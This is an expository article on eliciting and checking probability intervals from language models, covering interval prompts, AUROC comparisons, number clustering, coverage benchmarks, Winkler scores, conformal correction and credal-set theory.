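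The possibility prompt asks the model to rate how plausible each answer is, from 0 (impossible) to 1 (fully plausible), and how plausible it is that the right answer is missing from the list. The scores don't have to add up to a fixed total, so two answers can both be rated fully plausible. The program divides all the scores by the largest and uses the second-largest result as the measure of uncertainty. For example, scores of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2 become 1, 0.5 and 0.25, so the uncertainty is 0.5.

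For the betting and interval prompts, a program checks the sums and repeats the question until the answer passes. Models need such checks. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that when models gave a confidence for each of four mutually exclusive options, the total averaged more than 100%, however the researchers measured confidence.

### Turning the bounds into a score

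To compare intervals with plain confidence, Yang and colleagues needed one uncertainty score per question. They started from a measure called maximum mean imprecision, which is the largest gap between the upper and lower probability of any group of answers. The number of groups grows exponentially with the number of answers, so they used a simple ceiling on the measure instead:

$$U = 1 - \sum_y \underline{p}(y)$$

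Here $\underline{p}(y)$ is the lower probability of answer $y$. This is a ceiling because the lower probability of any group of answers is at least the sum of its members' lower probabilities, and the group's upper probability is at most 1 minus the sum of the other answers' lower probabilities. The gap between the two therefore cannot exceed 1 minus the sum of all the answers' lower probabilities.

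Suppose a model assigns lower probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 to three answers. They sum to 0.8, so the score is 0.2, the share of probability that the model has not committed to any answer. The score is 0 if the lower probabilities sum to 1, and 1 if they are all zero.

This score does not use the upper probabilities, so it can be the same whether the ranges allow many distributions or only one. In the example, the score is 0.2 whether the model gives upper probabilities of 0.7, 0.4 and 0.3 or of 0.6, 0.25 and 0.15. The first set allows many distributions, but the second allows only one, because its values sum to exactly 1 and each answer must therefore have its maximum probability.

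To predict whether one chosen answer is right, Yang and colleagues instead use the width of that answer's interval, which depends on the upper probability. But their program checks only the lower probabilities. In the example, the other two answers have a combined probability of at least 0.3, so the first answer's upper probability cannot coherently exceed 0.7. If a model gives 0.9, the program still accepts it and treats the interval as 0.4 wide instead of 0.2.

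### An experiment with shifted letters

The amount of uncertainty in a real question is rarely known, so Yang and colleagues built an artificial task in which they could control it. The model receives pairs of letter strings and must infer the rule that turns one into the other. The rule moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet and then moves the last letter to the front, so APPLE becomes NCCYR and then RNCCY. To add noise, the program changes each letter of the output to lower case with some probability, so RNCCY might become RnCCy. The grader ignores case, so all such spellings count as correct.

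Yang and colleagues varied the amount of noise and the number of examples separately. Noise creates first-order uncertainty, since even someone who knows the rule can't predict which letters will be lower case. Extra examples reduce second-order uncertainty because they help the model work out the rule. They ran each setting 25 times with GPT-5 mini, a smaller version of GPT-5.

With 80 examples, plain uncertainty (1 minus the stated confidence) and the entropy of the betting prices rose roughly linearly as the noise increased from 0% to 50%. The interval and pooling scores hardly moved, and the possibility score rose somewhat. With the noise fixed at 25%, adding examples reduced the model's errors and narrowed its intervals, but plain uncertainty stayed high.

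A model that always gave the same interval width would also produce a flat line in the noise test, so that result would mean little without the test that varied the examples. Together, the two tests are good evidence that this model's intervals respond more to missing information than to noise. But they cover only one small model and one rule, and they compare the shapes of the curves rather than their levels. For pooled answers, the uncertainty score stayed around 0.5 to 0.65 while the error rate fell from roughly 0.5 to 0.1, so a user who read the score as the chance of error would be badly misled.

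### Results on real questions

Yang and colleagues then tested GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on three sets of questions. MMLU-Pro contains hard multiple-choice questions, while MAQA and AmbigQA are open-ended and mix clear questions with unclear ones. They drew 200 questions from each set and repeated the experiment five times.

They measured success by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Here, this is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half. Suppose two wrong answers score 0.4 and 0.1, and two right answers score 0.2 and 0.05. The wrong answer scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

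The table shows the mean and standard deviation across the five repetitions, for clear questions only. In "Top four", the model is prompted for the four most likely answers with a probability for each, and only the first answer's probability is used.

| Method | GPT-5, MMLU-Pro | GPT-5, MAQA | GPT-5, AmbigQA | Gemini, MMLU-Pro | Gemini, MAQA | Gemini, AmbigQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain confidence | 0.859 ± 0.019 | 0.758 ± 0.019 | 0.776 ± 0.014 | 0.733 ± 0.022 | 0.689 ± 0.026 | 0.669 ± 0.021 |
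| Top four | 0.873 ± 0.014 | 0.767 ± 0.009 | 0.767 ± 0.014 | 0.765 ± 0.023 | 0.703 ± 0.029 | 0.670 ± 0.009 |
| Interval | 0.862 ± 0.008 | 0.771 ± 0.006 | 0.771 ± 0.004 | 0.786 ± 0.029 | 0.730 ± 0.009 | 0.713 ± 0.019 |
| Pooling | 0.880 ± 0.012 | 0.775 ± 0.007 | 0.793 ± 0.013 | 0.747 ± 0.020 | 0.698 ± 0.020 | 0.598 ± 0.047 |
| Possibility | 0.874 ± 0.022 | 0.723 ± 0.018 | 0.743 ± 0.023 | 0.786 ± 0.016 | 0.681 ± 0.011 | 0.678 ± 0.009 |

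With GPT-5, the interval prompt scored within about 0.013 of plain confidence on all three sets, and slightly below it on AmbigQA. These differences are no larger than the spread across runs. With Gemini, the interval prompt scored 0.04 to 0.05 higher than plain confidence on each set, about twice the typical spread. It also had the best average rank of the ten methods that Yang and colleagues compared, mainly because it never did badly. Pooling did best on every set with GPT-5 but scored well below plain confidence on AmbigQA with Gemini.

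The question sets are small, which adds uncertainty that the spread across runs may not show. If a model got 30 of 200 questions wrong, the usual formula would give a standard error of about 0.05 for a single AUROC near 0.79. Comparing methods on the same questions cancels some of this error, but a lead of 0.003 is still too small to show that one method is better.

The betting prompt was instead used to detect unclear questions. It did this better than the alternatives with both models, and better than asking how likely the question was to be unclear. For cases where a question might be unclear and the model might also lack knowledge, Yang and colleagues multiplied the betting score by one of the second-order scores. The product predicted errors on the full AmbigQA set better than the methods they compared it with. However, the grader accepted only one reference answer per question, so it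 counted some valid answers to other readings of a question as errors.

The interval prompt used about as much compute as asking for plain confidence, since it needs only one call to the model. Pooling used more because it took five calls. All four prompts used less than half as much compute as the one earlier method in the comparison that separates the two kinds of uncertainty. That method has the model write clarified versions of each question and then samples answers to them.

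Yang and colleagues also checked whether the models' stated probabilities explained their choice of answer. On AmbigQA, the model's answer most often matched the one with the highest lower probability, which the maximin rule recommends. It less often matched the one with the highest upper probability or the highest point probability. This shows some consistency between the model's stated probabilities and its answers. It is weaker evidence that the bounds guided the choice, because a model could settle on an answer first and then give it the highest lower bound.

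### What the scores leave open

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If a model divided the width of every interval by ten, its AUROC would stay the same, although the narrower intervals would imply far more knowledge. The results therefore show that interval answers rank errors somewhat better in some settings, but not that answers to which a model gives a range of "60% to 80%" are right between 60% and 80% of the time.

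Yang and colleagues compared the interval score with one outside standard. For some questions, other researchers had estimated how often each answer appears alongside the question in a large body of text. The interval score predicted better than plain confidence how far the model's distribution of answers was from these frequencies. This is encouraging, but it is again a test of ranking, and the frequencies describe what people write, which may not be true.

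It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from the intervals. The interval prompt both asks for a range and makes the model consider all the candidate answers. The top-four prompt also makes the model consider alternatives, but asks only for point probabilities. With Gemini, it achieved about 60% of the interval prompt's gain over plain confidence on MMLU-Pro and a third on MAQA, but almost none on AmbigQA.

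A fairer comparison would use point probabilities that cover all the answers and sum to 1. Wang, Ma and Liu (2025), in *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt*, tested that format, though not against intervals. With GPT-4.1 on three sets of multiple-choice questions, AUROC was 0.648 for plain confidence, 0.734 when the model gave its two best guesses, and 0.760 when it spread its confidence over all the options. The expected calibration error fell from 0.263 to 0.136. When Wang and colleagues dropped the requirement that the numbers sum to 1, AUROC fell to 0.680. Point probabilities can thus improve on plain confidence at least as much as intervals did with Gemini, although the models and questions differ. Yang and colleagues used such a format in their betting prompt but left it out of their comparison on clear questions. Adding it would show how much the range itself contributes.

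Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Probability Is Not Enough*, point out that when a model reasons about its answer and its confidence together, the choice of confidence prompt can change the reasoning and lower accuracy in mathematics. A comparison of formats should therefore also report whether the answers got worse.

### Newer models

GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are no longer current, and Yang and colleagues tested no Claude model. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication of the interval prompt on a newer model. Researchers have tested related formats on some newer models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, so a replication would be easy to run.

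*Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) reports the closest test, which includes those three models. The prompt asks for five probability estimates, each with a weight for how likely that estimate is. One question described Tomasz, a keen hiker and birdwatcher, and asked how likely it was that he drove a long-haul truck and belonged to a birdwatching club. GPT-6.1 Sol gave 2% when asked for a single number. When asked for five, it gave estimates from 0.5% to 5%, a spread that the single number doesn't show, but their weighted average was 1.925%, which is practically the same as the single estimate.

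Jhang specified 45 tests in advance, on familiar biases such as anchoring and neglect of base rates. Eleven found an effect in the predicted direction. Only one of these effects was larger than the minimum Jhang had set in advance as worth caring about, and it was an increase in error. When told that an event had happened, gpt-oss-120b gave it a probability further below 100% if it had to give five estimates.

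A later experiment in the same project compared asking for five estimates with asking for five estimates and weights. Asking for weights raised the average error on probability problems by 2.75 percentage points. For a given set of answers, whether the average was weighted changed the error by only about 0.05 points, so the error rose because asking for weights changed the model's estimates. Asking for bounds could shift estimates in a similar way, so a replication of the interval prompt should also check whether the middle of the range moves.

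Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026), in *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*, cite Yang and colleagues but compute the bounds instead of asking the model for them. They train several small add-ons to the same model, each in a slightly different way, and take the lowest and highest probability that the resulting versions give each answer. Unlike Yang and colleagues, they also compared the intervals with how often the answers were right. The observed accuracy lay inside the interval in 24 of 30 groups of answers. The method requires access to the model's weights, and the models had 7 to 9 billion parameters, so the result is weak evidence about the ranges that a large commercial model would write when asked.

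### Favourite numbers

Models' preference for certain numbers is also a problem for any format that asks them to write down probabilities. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models for a confidence from 0 to 100 on questions about general knowledge, mathematics and common misconceptions. Each model's three most frequent numbers made up between 78% and 92% of its answers, and no model used more than 28 of the 101 possible values.

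| Model | Most common value | Share of answers | Multiples of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 | 42.1% | 94.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 68.4% | 96.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90 | 35.6% | 88.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 90 | 38.9% | 90.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 95 | 51.2% | 92.1% |
| Qwen3-30B | 100 | 55.8% | 95.3% |

The German inflation survey found that people also favour multiples of five. The survey researchers worried most about answers of 50%, but these models tend to give answers at the confident end of the scale and are often overconfident. When Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100, it was right 79% of the time. When GPT-5.2 gave 95, it was right 85% of the time.

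The preference persisted when Dai and Wang changed the scale. On a scale from 3 to 38, only 7 of the 36 whole numbers are multiples of five, yet these made up at least 58% of every model's answers. Some models also wrote numbers well outside the scale. This suggests that the answers reflect habits with particular numbers as well as any estimate of confidence. For every model, confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones slightly more efficiently on a scale from 0 to 20 than on one from 0 to 100. Each step on the 0 to 20 scale is worth five percentage points, so models that mostly use multiples of five lose little by using it.

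*Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026) shows how this clustering limits the choice of confidence cut-offs. When Qwen3-32B classified film reviews as positive or negative, it used only eight confidence values, and more than half of its answers were exactly 95%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed the same pattern. A user might want to discard the least certain answers until at least 98% of the rest are right. Discarding 23.6% of them gives an accuracy of 97.9%, but the next possible cut-off discards 39.7%, because so many answers share the same confidence value.

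The model's internal probabilities, where the provider releases them, give finer information than the number it writes. When the model writes "95", it also gives some probability to other digits. Merdjanovska and colleagues averaged over these, which increased the number of values from eight to 630, and the user could then reach the target by discarding 28.1% of the answers.

Intervals could also succeed partly because stated confidences cluster around a few values. If most answers have a confidence of 95%, plain confidence can't rank them, and AUROC counts each tie as half a success. Two rounded numbers allow more combinations than one, so interval widths might break some of the ties. Yang and colleagues did not test this, but counting the distinct scores each prompt produces would be a simple start.

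### Asking a model whether it rounded

The dementia survey followed up on round numbers by asking people whether their answer was exact. Nobody appears to have published a test of this follow-up on a language model, although two existing prompts are similar. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) includes an instruction not to favour round numbers unnecessarily, which may change the number but does not show whether the model had a more exact one. A prompt in *I-CALM* (2026) lets the model say "I don't know" and then asks for its best guess anyway, much as the interviewers asked people who gave a range to pick a single number. But it also requires four decimal places, which makes a vague belief look exact.

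The following procedure is therefore a proposal. After the model gives a percent chance, the user asks in the same conversation whether the number was exact or rounded, as the dementia interviewers did. If the model answers that it rounded, it can then give an unrounded number or a range.

Models often change an answer when a user questions it, so the experiment needs a control group of conversations in which the user asks for the number again without mentioning rounding or ranges. In another group, the user could offer the option of a range from the start, as the German business survey did. Unlike a survey respondent, a model can answer the same question under every design, in separate conversations.

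The questions should include some for which the right response is known. The model should give exactly 50% for a fair coin and a wide range for a match between two unknown teams. The letter-shifting task could supply cases in between, where the range should narrow as the model sees more examples. If the model instead puts the same ten points around every number, it has only learned to phrase its answers as ranges, and they carry no information about its uncertainty.

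Researchers could also count how often the range excludes the model's first number, as it often did in the dementia study. A low share would not prove that the model's beliefs were more stable than people's, because the first number is still in the conversation and the model can build a range around it. An answer of "rounded" also doesn't mean the same thing from a model as from a person, because a person who rounds may have a more exact number in mind, while a model that writes "70%" may never have had one. Where the digit probabilities are available, researchers could check whether they are more spread out when the model says it rounded than when it says "exact". If they are not, the user can learn little from the model's answer to the follow-up about how it arrived at the number.

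## Checking a range against what happened

A forecaster gives Red a 60% to 80% chance of winning, and Red loses. The loss doesn't show that she was wrong, because her range implied a 20% to 40% chance of it, and a win wouldn't have shown that she was right. The outcome counts as 0 or 1, so it can't fall between 0.6 and 0.8. A point probability of 70% has the same problem, so checking either kind of forecast requires many forecasts and their outcomes.

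### Counting events against the bounds

Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, defines calibration for any set of forecasts, whether or not they all give the same number. Point probabilities are calibrated if they add up to the number of events that happen. Ten forecasts of 60% call for six events, and so do five of 40% together with five of 80%. For probability intervals, the number of events must lie between the sum of the lower probabilities and the sum of the upper ones:

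$$\sum_i \underline{p}_i \;\leq\; \sum_i y_i \;\leq\; \sum_i \overline{p}_i$$

Here $y_i$ is 1 if event $i$ happens and 0 if it does not.

Suppose a model gives ten events a chance of 50% to 80% each. The lower probabilities add up to 5 and the upper ones to 8, so the model passes if five to eight of the events happen and fails otherwise. Ten forecasts are too few for a reliable test, though. Even if each event has a 65% chance, independently of the others, the count falls outside 5 to 8 about 18% of the time. With 1,000 such events, the count would practically never fall outside 500 to 800.

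A model can also pass with ranges that are useless or wrong. Höltgen notes that the vacuous interval always passes, since "0% to 100%" for ten events allows any count from 0 to 10. A tester therefore has to consider width too, and prefer the narrower of two sets of ranges that both pass. Errors can also cancel. If a model gives 90% to 100% to ten events that all fail to happen, and 0% to 10% to ten others that all happen, its bounds add up to 9 and 11. Ten events happen, so it passes despite being wrong every time. Testing groups of forecasts with similar intervals separately fixes this, and the ifo managers' ranges failed that test at the pessimistic end. Höltgen groups events by what is at stake, because the sums then bound the decision-maker's total payoff.

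*Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026) reports AI forecasts of whether Phase 3 cancer trials would reach completion, which show how a range built from repeated answers can fail. Claude's forecasts averaged 65.8%, but 75.4% of the trials reached completion. Its forecast for a given trial typically varied by only about 2 percentage points between runs. Someone who took the lowest and highest answers from several runs, as in Yang and colleagues' pooling prompt, would therefore get ranges only a few points wide, and even their upper ends would predict too few completions overall. DeepSeek gave the same forecast in all six runs for 43% of trials, which would produce a range of zero width, and jumped between 0% and 100% for another 21%, which would produce a range that rules nothing out.

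### Intervals for quantities

An interval for a quantity is easier to check, because the true value eventually becomes known and lies either inside or outside the interval. Coverage is the share of intervals that contain the true value, so 90% intervals should have a coverage of 90%. Language models' intervals usually have much lower coverage than they should.

The most recent models tested this way include GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Leban, Saarinen and Sun (2026), in *CausalDS*, gave twelve models simulated data and had them write code to estimate how much one variable affects another. The researchers had generated the data from known equations, so they could check whether each 95% interval contained the true effect. Coverage, the share of intervals that did, was 39% overall and 46% for GPT-6 Astra. In 72% of the misses, the estimate was close to the true effect but the interval was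 too narrow, and the typical interval of this kind would have had to be 2.7 times as wide to include it. Coverage fell from 79% on clean data to 29% on the noisiest. The intervals came mostly from standard statistical formulas in the models' code, so they reflect the choice of analysis at least as much as any sense the models have of what they know.

*QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) tests models on questions closer to what a user might ask. Eleven models could search a collection of news articles before forecasting 1,000 quantities, such as the annual shortfall in the world's silver supply. The target was 90% coverage, but the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached 79.1%. Grok 4 reached 76.4% and GPT-5.4 reached 75.3%. The models gave wider intervals where their estimates were further off, but not wide enough. When the prompt didn't specify a confidence level, GPT-5.4's coverage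 dropped to 68.2%.

Coverage was much lower still in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026), where models estimated population statistics from memory. Their 95% intervals contained the true value between 9% and 44% of the time, depending on the model and its reasoning effort. Coverage was 42.6% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.5% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. More reasoning effort widened the intervals but did not significantly increase coverage.

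The wording may explain part of this. In one question, Hobor and colleagues ask for the percentage of Germans who are extremely conscientious, with a "95% confidence interval". Published surveys use that term for sampling error alone, so a model that imitates them would give a narrow margin however uncertain its estimate was. Asking instead for "a range you are 95% sure contains the true figure" would test this explanation.

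Even wide ranges can miss the true value. In *Algorithmic Blindness in Large Language Models* (2026), models predicted how well various algorithms would perform. Their ranges were 8 to 27 times as wide as the true confidence intervals, yet seven of the eight models' ranges contained the true value less often than random ranges, which contained it 36.5% of the time. Not every model is overconfident on every task, however. *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming for Prediction and Classification of Target Variables* (2026) had models build prediction networks and predict a range for each network's score. Grok's ranges were right for 20 of 24 networks. Claude Opus's were right for only 9 of 19, but its misses were more often too pessimistic than too optimistic.

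### FermiEval and the Winkler score

*Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (2022) included about 30,000 numerical questions for training models to give calibrated intervals. The best-known recent test is FermiEval, which Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues published in *LLMs are Overconfident* (October 2025). It uses rough estimation questions from Science Olympiad, a school competition. One example is how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania (about $10^{13}$). The model gives two whole numbers, $L$ and $U$, and a probability that the answer lies between $10^L$ and $10^U$.

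Epstein and colleagues tested GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and a small Grok model, all inexpensive models at the time. Their 99% intervals contained the answer only about 65% of the time. Raising the target barely helped. GPT-4o mini's intervals contained the answer 63% of the time with a target of 90%, 59% with 95% and 64% with 99%. Epstein and colleagues suggest that a model behaves as if it had access to only some of the plausible answers each time, and so leaves out the extremes. The newer models in QuantSightBench widened their intervals for higher targets, but not enough.

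The probabilities GPT-4o mini assigned to different exponents seem to reflect its uncertainty better than the ranges it wrote. When Epstein and colleagues built intervals from those probabilities, coverage rose to between 85% and 90%.

Coverage alone is easy to game, since an endless interval always contains the answer. The Winkler score, which the statistician Robert Winkler proposed in 1972, penalizes both width and misses:

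$$S = (U - L) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(L - y,\, 0) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(y - U,\, 0)$$

Here $y$ is the true value and $\alpha$ is the allowed share of misses, which is 0.01 for a 99% interval. Lower scores are better. Suppose a model gives $10^5$ to $10^8$ as its 99% interval, and we measure distances in powers of ten. If the answer is $10^7$, the score is 3, the width of the interval. If the answer is $10^{10}$, the interval misses by 2, and the score is 3 + 200 × 2 = 403. An interval from $10^4$ to $10^{11}$ would have scored 7 in both cases.

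The factor $2/\alpha$ makes the score proper. Raising the upper end by a small step always adds that step to the width, but it reduces the penalty for a miss by $2/\alpha$ times the step if the answer lies higher. Raising it is therefore worthwhile as long as the chance of a higher answer exceeds $\alpha/2$. A forecaster with a 99% target should set the upper end where she sees a 0.5% chance of a higher answer. The same reasoning applies to the lower end.

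Qin and Andriushchenko apply the score to logarithms, so that questions about very large numbers don't dominate the average. By this measure, GPT-5.1 did better than GPT-5.4, although its coverage was slightly lower (74.6% against 75.3%). At the 90% target, the intervals built from GPT-4o mini's internal probabilities had higher coverage than the ones it wrote, but a worse score (33.3 against 27.9).

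### Conformal correction

If a model's intervals are too narrow in a regular way, a researcher can widen them afterwards. Conformal correction uses questions with known answers to work out by how much. In Epstein and colleagues' version, the researcher first computes how far each answer lies outside the model's interval:

$$s_i = \max(L_i - y_i,\; y_i - U_i)$$

Each value is negative if the answer lies inside the interval. The researcher sorts the $n$ values from smallest to largest and picks the one in position $(1-\alpha)(n+1)$, rounded up. The researcher then moves both ends of each new interval outward by that value, or inward if it is negative.

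With 99 questions and a target of 90%, the researcher picks the 90th smallest value. If it is 2, an interval from $10^5$ to $10^8$ becomes $10^3$ to $10^{10}$. The method works however the model produced its intervals, as long as the new question comes from the same source as the old ones. The new question's value is then equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so the chance that it is no larger than the 90th of the 99 is at least 90 in 100. On FermiEval, the correction brought coverage close to every target, and it cut the Winkler score at the 99% target by 54% to 62%, depending on the model.

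FermiEval's correction widens every interval by the same amount. Hobor and colleagues instead multiply each interval's stated width by a common factor, which preserves the model's own distinction between easy and hard questions. Their corrected intervals also came close to the 95% target in most cases.

The guarantee applies only to average coverage, so coverage can still be too low on hard questions if it is too high on easy ones. The guarantee also no longer holds when the model changes. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) measured this for sets of candidate answers with a target coverage of 70%. Coverage was within 2 percentage points of the target when researchers used the model they had calibrated, but 15 to 22 points too low on average when they used a different one. Anyone using a commercial model would need to repeat the correction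 after each update.

### What coverage implies for probability intervals

If a user asks for 90% intervals and only 75% of them contain the truth, the 90% was wrong, but that figure is a point probability. The test doesn't measure how sure the model is of it. A model that underestimates how far off its numbers can be may well make its probability intervals too narrow too, but this evidence is indirect, because the same model could do well at one task and badly at the other.

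The tools for checking ranges on quantities don't work for ranges on probabilities either. Both the Winkler score and conformal correction need the distance between the interval and the true value, and nobody observes the true probability of a football result. If the outcome is used instead, as 0 or 1, a forecaster can get the best expected score by giving an uninformative range of 0% to 100%. For an event with a 70% chance, that range has a Winkler score of exactly 1 at the 90% level, where lower is better, while a range of 60% to 80% has an expected score of 6.6.

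### Tasks with known probabilities

Researchers can avoid this problem by building tasks in which they know the probability. Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbabilityBench*, did so with short memos about simulated cases. In one task, an AI worker may have leaked a secret letter by writing it into a 16-letter file name, at a position that depends on the type of report. The worker does this half the time, and all the other letters are random. One memo reveals that the secret letter is one of the eight from a to h, and the file name has an h in the relevant position. That would happen with probability 1/8 if the worker leaked the letter and 1/26 if it did not, so the chance of a leak is

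$$\frac{1/8}{1/8 + 1/26} = \frac{26}{34} \approx 76.5\%$$

A researcher can also count coverage for probability ranges, since a range of 70% to 85% contains this number and a range of 40% to 60% does not. Dai and colleagues asked their sixteen models only for point probabilities, but the same memos would work for ranges.

However, 76.5% is the right answer for someone who knows how the simulation works, which the memo doesn't explain. The models had to infer it from 25 example memos with known outcomes. A model that hasn't found the rule might sincerely answer "40% to 60%". If its ranges often miss the right answer, they are too narrow given how little it has worked out, but it may still be reporting its beliefs accurately.

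### Ranges as evidence grows

Another indirect check is to give the model more evidence and see whether its ranges narrow. For example, if a coin of unknown bias lands heads in half of 100 tosses, a 95% range for its chance of heads should extend about 10 percentage points either side of 50%. If it lands heads in half of 400 tosses, the range should extend about 5 points either side, so four times the evidence halves the width. In the letter-shifting task, GPT-5 mini's intervals narrowed with more examples.

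But a narrower range is an improvement only if it still contains the truth, and more evidence can make a model's estimates worse. Dai and colleagues raised the number of example memos from 0 to 50 in a task about whether a journal would accept a paper. They measured error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the stated probabilities equal the true ones. The error fell from 0.248 to 0.203 for Jev, a model designed to output probabilities, but rose from 0.199 to 0.411 for GPT-5.6 Luna. If Luna had also given narrower ranges as the memos increased, it would have looked better informed while its estimates got worse.

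Conventional statistics can go wrong in the same way. In *Partial pooling beats synthetic respondents as estimators, not as covariates* (2026), the 95% intervals from a standard method of adjusting survey results contained the true value 85.8% of the time with a sample of 50 and 81.9% of the time with a sample of 800. The larger sample narrowed the intervals but left the method's bias unchanged.

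A stricter test would combine the two checks by asking for probability intervals on ProbabilityBench with 0, 10, 25 and 50 examples. The intervals should narrow as the number of examples increases and still contain the known probability.

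## Sets of probabilities and where they come from

A credal set, unlike a list of separate intervals, also shows how beliefs about different events are related. Formally, it is a non-empty set $\mathcal{P}$ of probability distributions over the same outcomes. The lower probability of an event $A$ is the smallest probability that any member of the set gives it, and the upper probability is the largest:

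$$\underline{P}(A)=\min_{p\in\mathcal{P}}p(A),\qquad \overline{P}(A)=\max_{p\in\mathcal{P}}p(A)$$

### What separate intervals lose

Suppose Red plays Blue in a league match, which can end in a draw. Ada is sure that Red's chance of winning is 10 percentage points higher than Blue's, but she can only put the chance of a draw somewhere between 10% and 50%. At one end of her credal set, the probabilities of a Red win, a draw and a Blue win are 30%, 50% and 20%. At the other end they are 50%, 10% and 40%, and the other members of the set lie in between.

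Ada tells Ben her three intervals (30% to 50% for Red, 10% to 50% for a draw, 20% to 40% for Blue) but doesn't mention the 10-point gap between Red and Blue. Ben adopts the set of all distributions that fit those intervals. His set includes 30% for Red, 30% for a draw and 40% for Blue, which Ada rules out.

Ada can conclude that Red is more likely to win than Blue, but Ben can't. This affects how they would value a bet that wins a dollar if Red wins, loses a dollar if Blue wins and breaks even on a draw. The expected profit is 10 cents under every distribution in Ada's set, while in Ben's set the expected result ranges from a loss of 10 cents to a profit of 30 cents. More intervals would not have helped Ben, because the two sets give the same range for every event, including combined ones such as "Red does not lose" (60% to 80%).

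Intervals for single outcomes are popular because they require few numbers. Ten possible answers need only 20, a lower and an upper bound for each. Giving a lower probability for every combination of $n$ outcomes takes $2^n-2$ numbers, or 1,022 for ten outcomes, as Destercke, Dubois and Chojnacki explain in *Unifying Practical Uncertainty Representations* (2008).

Like many authors, they also require a credal set to include every mixture, or weighted average, of its members. Mixing never changes the interval for an event, since an average can't lie outside the range of the numbers that go into it. But it can add opinions that nobody held. In an example adapted from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one scout gives Red a 1/3 chance in each of two matches, another gives 2/3, and both consider the results independent. An equal mixture gives Red a 1/2 chance in each match but a 5/18 chance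 of winning both, where independence would require 1/4. Under the mixture, a win in one match is evidence about the other, which both scouts deny.

### When stated intervals fit together

If exactly one of the outcomes will happen, intervals for them fit at least one distribution only if the lower probabilities sum to no more than 1 and the upper probabilities to no less:

$$\sum_x \underline{p}(x)\;\leq\;1\;\leq\;\sum_x \overline{p}(x)$$

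Intervals of 50% to 60% for Red, 30% to 40% for a draw and 30% to 40% for Blue are inconsistent because their lower probabilities sum to 110%. Someone who used those lower probabilities as prices for buying a bet on each outcome would lose money whatever the result.

A stricter condition requires that every bound be reachable, meaning that some distribution in the set attains it. For every outcome $x$,

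$$\overline{p}(x)+\sum_{y\neq x}\underline{p}(y)\leq 1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \underline{p}(x)+\sum_{y\neq x}\overline{p}(y)\geq 1$$

*Credal Valuation Networks for Machine Reasoning Under Uncertainty* (2022) includes a short derivation of the condition on upper probabilities. A distribution that gives $x$ its upper probability must still give every other outcome at least its lower probability, and the total is 1, so the upper probability of $x$ plus the lower probabilities of the other outcomes cannot exceed 1. Sangalli, Krak and De Campos (2025), in *Towards conservative inference in credal networks using belief functions*, call intervals that meet this condition and the others coherent.

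Suppose a forecaster gives Red 30% to 70%, a draw 20% to 30% and Blue 20% to 40%. Many distributions fit these intervals, but none gives Red more than 60%, because a draw and a Blue win have at least 40% between them. If she bets according to her intervals, she won't sell a ticket that pays $1 if Red wins for less than 70 cents. But she will pay 20 cents each for similar tickets on a draw and on Blue, and buying both has the same effect as selling the Red ticket for 60 cents.

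A user who receives intervals that fit no distribution has to ask again, but an unreachable bound can be corrected with arithmetic alone. Lowering Red's upper bound from 70% to 60% removes no distribution from the set, so a program that checks a language model's intervals could make the correction itself.

### When learning widens the interval

The standard way to update a credal set is to update each member separately, using ordinary conditional probability, and to drop any member that gave the new information zero probability. If Ada and Ben learn that the match had a winner, Ada's interval for Red becomes 56% to 60%, since 50/(50+40) is 56% and 30/(30+20) is 60%. Ben's becomes 43% to 71%. This large difference comes from the 10-point gap, which the original intervals left out.

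Updating can also widen an interval, which is known as dilation. Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman published the first systematic study of it in 1993. Take a fair coin and a bent coin whose chance of heads could be anything from 10% to 90%. Someone tosses both out of sight and reports only whether they match. Before the report, the chance that the fair coin landed heads is exactly 50%. Suppose the coins match. For a member of the set that gives the bent coin a chance $x$ of heads,

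$$p(\text{fair coin heads}\mid\text{match})=\frac{\tfrac12 x}{\tfrac12 x+\tfrac12(1-x)}=x$$

The interval for the fair coin therefore widens from exactly 50% to the range 10–90%. If the coins don't match, the probability is $1-x$, which gives the same interval.

The philosopher Roger White considers this a defect. The report seems irrelevant to the fair coin, and anyone who knows that her interval will be 10% to 90% whatever she hears should apparently adopt that interval now. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that the report is irrelevant only to a member of the set that gives the bent coin exactly 50%. Someone who thinks the bent coin probably landed heads has good reason to take a match as evidence that the fair coin landed heads too, and the reverse holds for someone who thinks the bent coin probably landed tails. A group of such people would agree about the fair coin before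 the report and reasonably disagree about it afterwards.

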